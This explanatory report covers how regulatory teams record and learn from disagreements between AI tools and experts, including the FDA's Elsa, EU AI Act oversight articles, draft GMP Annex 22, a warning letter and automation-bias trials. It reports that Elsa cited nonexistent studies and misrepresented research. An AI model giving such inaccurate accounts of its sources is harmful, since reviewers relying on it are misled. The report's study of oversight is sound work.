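# When AI recommendations and regulatory experts disagree: recording, investigating and learning from the conflict

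## What counts as a disagreement, and where regulatory teams meet one

Regulatory teams prepare, check or decide regulatory matters. Some work in companies that make regulated products, in departments such as regulatory affairs, drug safety, quality or compliance. Others work in the agencies that oversee those companies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Much of the job on both sides is reading documents and answering narrow questions about them, for example whether a side effect is serious or whether a change to a factory needs approval. AI tools now answer many of the same questions, and sometimes the expert would have answered differently.

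A disagreement occurs when the AI's output and an expert's own judgment differ on the same question. An override is an expert's decision to reject or change the AI's recommendation. A disagreement does not always lead to an override, because the expert may defer to the AI.

### Where AI gives an answer

Drug safety work, or pharmacovigilance, begins with a report that someone fell ill after taking a medicine. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus document by regulators, companies and academics under the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes the usual steps. Staff collect the report, triage it, enter the data, check their quality, assess the case medically and send it to other databases, such as a regulator's.

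Two judgments on that path invite dispute: seriousness and causality. A report is serious if the patient died or nearly died, was hospitalised or had to stay in hospital longer, was left with a lasting disability, or had a child with a birth defect, or if the event was medically important for some other reason. Seriousness is different from severity. A severe headache that passes in an hour is usually non-serious, while a mild reaction that puts someone in hospital overnight is serious. Legal reporting deadlines depend on this classification. Causality is whether the drug caused the event. The assessor considers the timing, the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and whether the symptoms faded once the patient stopped the drug, but the report often lacks some of this information. The use cases that CIOMS collected include language models that extract data from case reports, software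 that finds duplicates, and AI support for causality assessment.

Regulatory teams face different questions outside drug safety. A company that wants to change how it makes an approved drug has to classify the change, and software can propose the class. In the US, the class determines whether the company needs the FDA's approval first, only has to notify the agency, or can list the change in an annual report. Software can also check a product's label against other labels or new safety findings, draft parts of a submission, and rank sites for inspection.

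A classification has a short list of possible answers, so anyone can see whether the AI and the expert chose the same one. In a draft document, they may differ over one adjective on page 140, which counts as a disagreement only if the adjective changes what the document claims.

### Elsa, the FDA's internal tool

Elsa is an AI assistant that the FDA launched for its own staff on 2 June 2025. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. In its announcement, the FDA said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols (the plans for trials) and to identify high-priority inspection targets. It said Elsa could also summarise adverse events and compare labels.

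Staff gave mixed first accounts of Elsa, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* two days after the launch. Two senior officials said that Elsa, when asked to name the FDA commissioner, named a former one because its knowledge stopped in April 2024. A reviewer had better results after uploading test reports and asking questions about them, and found two minor mistakes when checking the answers against the documents. The reviewer attributed the better results to Elsa working from supplied documents, with little need for its outdated general knowledge.

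In July 2025 CNN published a harsher story. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, CNN spoke to six current and former employees. Three described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said that it cited studies that do not exist and misrepresented real research. One told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." NBC Palm Springs (2025), which carried CNN's report, added that Elsa could not open many of the documents that reviewers need to judge safety and effectiveness. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, acknowledged that Elsa can invent things, as other language models can. The press coverage was wide, but it goes back to one story and a handful of anonymous employees, so it establishes that the fault occurred but not how often.

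Version 4.0 of Elsa followed on 6 May 2026. According to the FDA (2026), it can generate documents, analyse data and run custom agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The agency also merged more than 40 data sources and systems into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it so that staff no longer have to upload each document by hand. Use had grown by then. The FDA reported in December 2025 that more than 70% of staff used Elsa voluntarily, and The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reported that over 80% used some form of generative AI by April 2026. None of the FDA's announcements of June 2025, December 2025 and May 2026 states how often staff rejected or corrected Elsa's output.

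The agency says in its May 2026 release that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Elsa's own disclaimers, as Al-Faruque described them, state that the tool is no "decision maker", that human experts must make all regulatory decisions and that users should verify its responses. This is a demanding standard for a tool meant to save time, and the release does not explain how staff meet it. An automated framework provides some support by testing language-model outputs against the agency's own datasets, according to the law firm Skadden's account of a May 2026 conference where FDA officials spoke. Skadden also reports that officials at the conference acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about promotional material, although the agency had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement communications.

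Responsibility for AI at the FDA has changed hands more than once. By July 2026 Walsh and Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed Elsa, had both left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported doubts about who now governed AI across the agency. In September the FDA created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. By November it had two councils to oversee and support its use of AI, which it described as "assistive", according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). That title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 has federal agencies use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" for the same technology.

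### In the loop and on the loop

CIOMS separates two forms of human oversight. Under human-in-the-loop oversight, the decision results from an interaction between a person and the machine. For example, a drug-safety assessor reads the report, sees the AI's suggested label and chooses one. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the machine decides, or returns its result, on its own, and a person checks it. For example, software might close reports it classifies as non-serious while an assessor reviews a sample of them each week. CIOMS wants the choice between the two to depend on the risk, which is determined by how much harm a wrong decision would do and whether the tool runs unchecked.

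FDA officials have their own phrase, "human in the lead". At the May conference, they said that AI makes no regulatory decisions today but would not rule it out for the future, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' note *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*.

The difference matters for studying disagreements because every case can produce one when a human is in the loop, but only the cases somebody opens can when a human is on the loop. The distinction is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because an assessor who approves 300 suggestions an hour is formally in the loop but has hardly looked at any of them.

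### What the expert does next

When the AI gives one answer and the expert, working without it, would have given another, four things can happen. They differ in what the team can find out afterwards.

The expert may reject the output. Since April 2026 the FDA has used AI to identify low-risk facilities as candidates for one-day inspections, and inspectors can widen an inspection once on site, according to Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*. An inspector who does so because the facility looks worse than its rating has in effect rejected the AI's answer, and others can see that the inspection ran longer.

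The expert may instead edit the output, for example by changing "possibly related" to "unlikely to be related" in a draft causality assessment. The change can be traced if the system keeps both the AI's wording and the final wording. Many edits only correct grammar or apply house style, so a raw count of edits will mix these with disagreements about substance.

An expert may also accept a recommendation they privately disagree with because the deadline is close, because rejecting it requires a written justification while accepting it takes one click, or because they begin to doubt a reading that was in fact sound. The system then logs an agreement, and nobody will count the disagreement unless someone wrote down the expert's view beforehand.

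The last possibility is that the AI omits something and nobody notices. For example, a summary of 300 adverse-event reports might leave out the only case of liver failure. An expert who reads only the summary can't form a judgment about that case, so strictly there is no disagreement, though there would have been one if the expert had read the reports. Omissions are harder to detect than invented references, which somebody can expose by trying to look them up. A reviewer who uploads the documents at least knows what the tool had to work with. Once Elsa searches HALO directly, the reviewer sees only what the search returned, so omissions may well become harder to spot.

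Normally, then, only rejections and edits are recorded. A team that measures disagreement by counting overrides will get too low a figure, and it cannot tell from the override log how far off the figure is.

### Who is right

Neither the AI nor the expert is always right, which gives four combinations.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | They agree, and the answer is correct | They disagree, and the expert's override would introduce an error |
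| AI wrong | They disagree, and the expert's override would prevent an error | Both err. If the question has only two possible answers, they agree |

In the bottom right cell, the AI and the expert are both wrong. On a yes-or-no question they must then have given the same answer, so the case looks the same as one where both are right. When there are more than two possible answers, as with grades of causality, they can also disagree and both be wrong.

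The expert has the training and, at the FDA, makes the final decision. That authority makes the expert responsible for the decision, but not necessarily right. There are good reasons to trust experts on certain questions. According to Skadden's account of the May conference, Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, said that an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing which studies were well done. If the three are the careful ones, a toxicologist who sides with them is right to reject the summary. Musser also noted that AI can find patterns in inspection data that human reviewers might miss, and in such a case an expert's failure to see a pattern is weak evidence that none exists. Tiffany Branch, another FDA official, said that AI brings its own forms of bias to enforcement letters, just as a human reviewer does.

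Musser also notes that a tool's output can vary from one query to the next. An expert may ask the same question about the same file on Monday and Tuesday, and disagree with the first answer but agree with the second. Experts are not entirely consistent either, and two competent doctors can read the same report, if it has little detail, and differ about the cause.

People can also trust a machine's output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output without enough scrutiny, and experimenters have shown it in several professions. The opposite is undue dismissal of a correct output, as when an assessor who found one invented reference in Elsa's output stops reading anything it produces. Both terms describe how a person treated the output, so neither can be proved just from whether the output was correct. An expert can study a wrong output carefully and still accept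 it, or reject a correct one for reasons that were sound given the information in the file.

### An invented example

The following team does not exist, and all its numbers are made up. They stay the same wherever the example returns.

A drug-safety team receives 4,000 adverse-event reports in a month. An expert, working unaided, classifies each report as serious or non-serious. The AI then classifies the same reports. The two agree on 3,800 reports and disagree on 200. In 140 of those 200, only the AI classified the report as serious, and in the other 60, only the expert did.

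The AI and the expert agree on 95% of reports. The question has two possible answers, so exactly one side is wrong in each of the 200 disputed reports. If the expert is always right, the AI raised 140 false alarms and missed 60 serious reports. If the AI is always right, the expert missed 140 serious reports and raised 60 false alarms. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the counts. Missing a serious report is worse than raising a false alarm, because the report may reach the regulator late and delay a warning to patients, while a false alarm takes the team some hours of urgent work on a case that could have waited.

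The order of work also affects how many conflicts a team records. If the expert had seen the AI's label first, some of the 200 would probably have become private disagreements. The team would then have logged fewer conflicts and a higher rate of agreement, even though neither the AI nor the expert had improved.

The two agreed on the other 3,800 reports. If both were wrong on 1% of those, 38 reports would have the wrong label, and a review of disagreements would find none of them.

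## What law and guidance require of the team

Whether the invented team must record anything about its 200 disputed reports depends on which texts apply to it and how binding they are. EU regulations and sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) bind the people they cover. A draft binds nobody until an authority adopts it, but companies prepare for drafts because inspectors may soon expect companies to follow them. Guidance and expert consensus are advice, so a team may work differently if it can defend its choice.

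Few of these texts were written with disagreements in mind. They cover logs, oversight and review, so a team has to work out for itself what those duties mean when its expert and its AI give different answers.

### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems and are divided between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use one in their work. A drug company that buys a case-processing tool is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

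Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help people notice a risk or monitor how the system runs. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, and those logs must identify the people who verified a match. For any other system, a log of the AI's output and the time would probably be enough, even if it didn't show that an expert had disagreed.

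Article 14, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Paragraph 4(d), the part most relevant to disagreement, requires that an overseer be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. An assessor who approves 300 suggestions an hour formally has this power but may not have time to use it. The article requires that overriding be possible, but it doesn't require anyone to record an override or give a reason for it.

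The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An assessor who needs a manager's signature to reject an output, but not to accept one, arguably has too little authority. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A run of overrides is one of the earliest warnings a deployer could get, and a deployer that doesn't count them will struggle to explain how it monitored the system.

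Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That is short for a dispute about causality, because new cases may take a year to show who was right. If the company deletes its logs after six months, the AI's original answer may be gone by then.

### Which tools are high-risk

Most tools that regulatory teams use are probably not high-risk. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products and their safety components, when the product is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act and needs an outside assessment before sale. Those laws cover medical devices, as National Law Review notes, but not medicines. The second applies to systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas such as employment, law enforcement and access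 to public services.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Annex III list is exhaustive, and only a formal amending act can add to it. The list does not include sorting adverse-event reports. The table gives an unofficial reading of how the two tests apply to the kinds of tool regulatory teams encounter.

| What the tool does | High-risk? | Reason |
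|---|---|---|
| Labels adverse-event reports serious or non-serious | Probably not | In neither annex |
| Classifies manufacturing changes, compares labels, drafts submissions | Probably not | In neither annex |
| Ranks factories for inspection | Probably not | Assesses companies, not people |
| Works as a medical device, or as its safety component, and needs outside assessment | Yes | Annex I |
| Helps a public body decide whether a person qualifies for a healthcare service | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Annex III, public services |
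| Rates the performance of the team's own reviewers | Probably | Annex III, employment |

A team might not expect the last row to apply to it. A drug-safety department whose classifier is not high-risk might buy a second AI system to score its assessors on how often they override the classifier well. That second system evaluates people at work, which is one of the listed uses.

The Commission's draft excludes systems that assess only companies from the uses that concern natural persons (human beings). But it counts self-employed professionals as natural persons in their commercial activity, so an inspection tool that rated individual doctors who run trial sites would need closer scrutiny than one that rated factories.

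Under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class, because the class depends on the system's purpose. A provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does not profile people and its role is limited, for example to a narrow procedural or preparatory task or to improving work that a person has already completed. A tool that runs after the expert has finished fits that last description better than one whose suggestion the expert reads first. If a provider splits a system into parts that look harmless but together influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would treat them as one system. It would treat AI agents that work together the same way.

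These guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which introduces the set, states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026 after an extension, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

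### The postponement

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for the stand-alone systems in Annex III were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for AI in products under the Annex I safety laws now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

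According to its recitals, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the rules mainly because technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that are to supervise the rules and assess products. It also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only speeds up work inside a regulated product, or checks quality in ways unrelated to safety, does not qualify.

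The Act's AI literacy duty covers ordinary tools as well as high-risk ones. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Omnibus softened this duty, and they must now take measures to support the development of that understanding. For a drug-safety team in Europe, this is for now a more immediate duty than anything in Articles 12, 14 or 26 of the Act. Teaching assessors when to distrust the classifier would be an obvious way to meet it.

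### The warning letter to Purolea

Lawyers at Arnold & Porter wrote in *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (March 2026) that a lack of AI-specific regulations was slowing the use of AI in drug manufacturing. Two weeks later, the FDA showed that it could act under the general rules when it sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2 April 2026), to the owner of a company in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic drug products.

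FDA investigators inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. They found insects, filth, leaves and clutter, and a loading-bay door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors when open. The company had released products without testing them for microbes. It had not tested its ingredients adequately and had relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit, the department that US rules make responsible for approving or rejecting products and procedures, had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of the products carried labels promising relief from shingles and genital herpes, and the FDA had approved neither product.

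One part of the letter concerns AI. Purolea had told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. It had used them to create its drug specifications (the limits a product must meet), its procedures, and the master records that govern how staff make each batch. The FDA accepted that a company may use AI to help write such documents, but said the company must then review them for accuracy and for compliance with manufacturing rules. Purolea had not done so, and the FDA cited this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

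The investigators also documented what the FDA called overreliance on AI. Section 211.100 requires process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product within specification. Purolea had distributed drugs without it. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never told it.

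Nobody noticed this omission, so there was no disagreement to record. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed to check the AI's documents against an independent list of what the rules require.

Purolea had already stopped making drugs. The FDA told the company that if it resumed production and used AI in this work, any output or recommendation must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. The agency also found the company's reply to the inspection inadequate because it lacked supporting documents, and recommended that a consultant audit the whole operation.

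Teams at other companies should read the letter with some caution, because the FDA had ample grounds for it without the AI, and a warning letter applies existing rules to one firm without making new ones. A lawyer told Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, that the action did not mean the agency was against AI. Still, section 211.22(c) covers every US drug manufacturer, and the FDA plainly does not think the duty to approve a procedure is any smaller when software wrote it. The agency demanded review and clearance from Purolea, but did not ask for a record of what the reviewer had changed or rejected.

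### Draft Annex 22

Drug factories in the EU follow a common guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which has annexes on special topics. The proposed Annex 22 would be the first on AI. Inspectors who work together through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates. The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to Scilife, a software vendor.

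Two clauses of that draft cover people who check a model's output. The first applies when a human operator makes the decision with the model's help and the company has therefore tested the model less thoroughly. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility as part of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. The second clause covers the same situation in daily operation, when the company should keep records of the human review. It may also have to check every output under a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well it has tested the model.

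Both clauses apply only when a company has reduced its testing because it relies on a person to review the model's output. That company has to show that the reviewer reviews the output properly. A company that has tested its model in full does not trigger the clauses merely by having someone look at the results. The draft does not expressly call for the operator's own answer, or for a reason where that answer differs from the model's, so a record of the review could consist of a name, a date and a tick.

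Most of the argument about the draft has been over a different provision, which, as GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports, excluded large language models, other generative AI and models that keep learning in use from critical manufacturing uses. The draft received about 1,300 comments, and EMA (2026) said in February that it expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. Many commenters wanted the rules to follow the risk of each use instead of banning a type of technology. Brendan Cuddy of EMA told Cell & Gene (2026) in May that the drafting group would decide whether to focus the text more on the model's impact on the product and less on whether the model is deterministic (always gives the same output for the same input) or probabilistic.

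EMA then held a two-day workshop. Outside experts presented evidence in an open session on 30 June, and the drafting group met in closed session the next day. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models as the open session's first topic. By then publication had slipped to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting. *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs updated on 19 October, still treated the text as a consultation draft.

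If the final version allows language models in critical work, the clauses on human review will matter more than they did in 2025. A company can't test such a model on every phrasing it will receive, so it would have to rely more on the person who reads the output.

### Drug safety and drug development

Manufacturing has rules, but drug safety has a consensus report, which CIOMS published in December 2025. The report is advice, so inspectors cannot cite a firm for departing from it. It recommends matching oversight to risk and monitoring a tool's performance in routine use, since a classifier that did well on last year's reports may do worse after a new product or a new type of report arrives. It also recommends testing the people who check the tool's output, including by planting known errors for them to find. A team that followed the report would need data on where its experts and its tool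 differed, but CIOMS does not require the team to explain each case.

EMA is preparing its own question-and-answer guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance. According to the June minutes, it plans a public consultation for the second quarter of 2027. It had surveyed regulators and companies about what the guidance should cover, and human oversight ranked first in the early results.

For drug development more widely, the FDA issued a draft guidance in January 2025 on whether an AI model is credible enough to support a regulatory decision. A company first states the question the model will help to answer and the model's exact role, which the FDA calls its context of use. It then judges the risk from how much the model's output influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how bad a wrong decision would be. If a model's output alone determines which trial patients can go home without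 monitoring for a life-threatening reaction, influence and consequence are both high, so the company needs strong evidence that the model works. The remaining steps are to plan, gather and document the evidence, then decide whether it is enough.

The draft covers evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including evidence gathered after approval. It excludes AI that only makes internal work more efficient, such as help with writing a submission, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. Much of the AI that regulatory teams use is therefore outside its scope. FDA guidance does not normally bind companies even when final, and anyone relying on this draft should first check whether the agency has replaced it. Since November 2026, FDA pages have used "super intelligence" for AI, so a search for the older term may miss newer material.

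Under both the FDA's draft and draft Annex 22, a human check can reduce the evidence a company needs about the model. In the FDA's draft, this is because other evidence lowers the model's influence, while draft Annex 22 accepts less testing where an operator decides. Both assume that the human would reject a bad output, and the reduction is justified only if that is true. If a reviewer has agreed with the model in all 5,000 cases, the model may be very good, or the reviewer may have stopped checking its outputs. A company that keeps no record of disagreements will find it hard to tell an inspector which explanation is correct.

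In January 2026 EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles of good AI practice in drug development, which EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* lists as general guidance. The principles are short and not binding. The most relevant one here is that companies should test the complete system, including how people and the AI interact, and not just the model. That would include how often experts depart from the AI's answer and what happens when they do, although the agencies don't spell this out. The two agencies are also working on a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, due in the last quarter of 2026 according to the June minutes.

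### The banks' rule on overrides

US banks had explicit guidance on overrides long before drug companies had any on AI. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter on the risks of statistical models. SR 11-7 assumed that users would sometimes ignore, alter or reverse a model's output on expert judgment, and treated such overrides as a sign that the model had limits or was not performing as intended. It said banks should evaluate the reasons for their overrides and track how they turned out. If overrides were frequent, or if they consistently improved on the model, the bank probably needed to revise or rebuild it.

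The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other banking regulators on 17 April as letter SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. Unlike SR 11-7, it has no passage on overrides and does not spell out an override log. It recommends that banks compare outputs with real outcomes, monitor models in use and listen to users' feedback, and it mentions that documentation helps in tracking "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". A bank could keep an override log as part of any of these practices.

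The revision is weaker in other ways. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act on unlawful or unsafe practices caused by poor control of models. They also excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so the revision gives no specific advice on using a language model to draft a bank's reports.

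Neither letter ever applied to drug companies or the FDA. The old passage is still worth copying, whatever its legal status, because overrides contain information about the model that someone should collect. The comparison with banking is limited, because a bank eventually learns whether a borrower it lent to repaid, while a drug-safety team may never learn for certain whether a drug caused a rash.

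### Where a record is required

None of these texts requires a reasoned record of each disagreement between an expert and an AI. SR 11-7, which is no longer in effect, came closest.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it means for recording a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Implied by logging and monitoring; no reasons required |
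| 21 CFR 211.22 and 211.100 | Binding on US drug manufacturers | Approval or rejection of documents; reasons where staff depart from a written procedure |
| Draft EU GMP Annex 22 | Draft, publication planned for early 2027 | Records of human review in some cases; no reasons required |
| CIOMS report | Advice | Implied by performance monitoring |
| FDA draft on AI credibility | Issued as a draft in January 2025 | Implied at most, where human review is part of the case for the model |
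| EMA-FDA principles | Advice | Implied by testing people and AI together |
| SR 11-7 | Replaced in April 2026 | Reasons for overrides, and tracking of results |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance that regulators do not enforce | Implied by monitoring and user feedback |

Even SR 11-7 covered only overrides, where experts rejected the model's output. If the hypothetical team had been a bank and its experts had accepted the AI's recommendation in 80 of their 200 disagreements, the guidance would have applied only to the other 120.

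The second row of the table contains the only binding duty to give reasons, and it applies only indirectly. Section 211.100(b) requires US drug manufacturers to record and justify any deviation from their written production and process-control procedures, so whether staff must justify overriding the AI depends partly on how the company writes its procedure. If the procedure requires staff to hold every batch the AI flags, an operator who releases a flagged batch deviates from it and must justify the release in writing. If it only requires staff to consider the flag, the same release is not a deviation, and the section does not require a reason.

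## Getting an expert judgment the AI has not shaped

Suppose the invented drug-safety team shows its expert the AI's label first and logs only rejections. Working unaided, the expert would have disagreed with the AI on 200 of the 4,000 reports. After seeing the labels, the expert accepts the AI's answer on 80 of those and rejects the other 120, so the log shows 97% agreement. The log would show the same figure if the AI were better and an unaided expert would have disputed only 120 labels, or if the expert had stopped reading the reports and rejected 120 labels more or less at random. To find out which of these happened, the team needs evidence from outside the log, such as the expert's answers recorded before seeing the AI's labels, or a set of cases in which somebody already knows the AI is wrong.

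Records of clicks and reading time can't reliably show whether an assessor has understood a case file, because scrolling through it without taking it in leaves much the same trace as reading it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes faulty in a way that the automatic checks missed. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent faults, and still felt highly confident. Some had run generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others had found evidence of it but misread it.

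An expert can also knowingly defer to the AI. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who incurs an extra penalty for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice. To illustrate its formula with invented numbers, suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a missed serious report a loss of 9. An expert who wants the lowest expected loss classifies a report as non-serious only if the chance that it is serious is at most 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose the AI recommends "non-serious", and the expert expects a false alarm raised against that advice to bring trouble with the manager, a further penalty of 2. The threshold rises to (1 + 2)/(1 + 9 + 2), or 25%. An expert who has considered the AI's view and still puts the chance at 20% will accept the label, but would have rejected it without the extra penalty. The log does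 not record the expert's 20% estimate. A rule that requires written reasons for rejecting the AI's recommendation, but not for accepting it, creates this kind of penalty.

### How experts respond to a wrong AI answer

Researchers studied this problem before doctors could consult language models. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), which *First, do NOHARM* (2025) cites, looked at how an AI's suggested ratings affected people reading breast X-rays. Trials from 2025 and 2026 use tools closer to the ones regulatory teams now have.

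*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about twice as large. About 70% of each group chose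 to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether physicians do worse with flawed recommendations than with none.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded the unaided answers of 46 dermatology physicians to 16 questions each. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

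A log of final answers, unlike the paired answers, would have missed the physician's original view in 127 of 219 conflicts (58%). In each conflict, either the physician or the AI was right at first and the other was wrong. Physicians adopted the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it was right, and dropped their own correct answer in 17 of the 48 where it was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers came with convincing sources, so something else about those cases may explain part of the difference. The result should still worry a team that relies on references to keep its experts alert.

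Experts sometimes abandon correct first judgments in narrower tasks too. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched sides to match the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent. It seemed to make the resulting errors larger, but the researchers had lost too much data to test this formally.

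*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* suggests that warnings can help. It reports a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such warnings are useful for making decisions but less so for studying disagreement, because the physician's answer then reflects output from four models.

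The largest experiment found almost no effect, though its setting, university admissions, was rather different. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective US university during its 2022 admissions round. They built two similarly accurate models that scored each of 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10, and showed admissions officers one of the two scores at random. The 14,305 applicants whom the two models scored differently were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

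The result is reassuring, but the standard error Lee and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the data don't rule out an increase of about a quarter in an applicant's chances. Both scores were also plausible, so the study didn't test how officers react to a plainly wrong one. The officers saw a coarse number beside a full application, while the physicians saw a worked-out answer. A draft causality assessment is more like what the physicians saw, so the medical trials are probably the better guide for that kind of output.

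### Four ways to order the work

A team can collect independent first judgments on every report, on some or on none. The table compares four arrangements for the invented team's 4,000 reports. An unaided judgment is assumed to take six minutes, and checking the AI's label or comparing it with an existing judgment is assumed to take one minute. Judging every report without AI would take 400 hours.

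| Order of work | Expert hours | Delay | What the team learns | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 67 | Least | Rejections and edits only | Low-risk work where mistakes are easy to reverse |
| Expert's answer first, then the AI's | 467 | An extra step on every report | Every disagreement and every change of mind | New tools, and decisions where one mistake does grave harm |
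| Both in parallel; expert sees only conflicts | 403 | Conflicts wait for a second look | Every disagreement | Short answers that software can compare |
| AI's answer first, except for a random 10% of reports | 107 | An extra step on sampled reports | An estimate of how often experts disagree, including when they would have given way | High-volume routine work |

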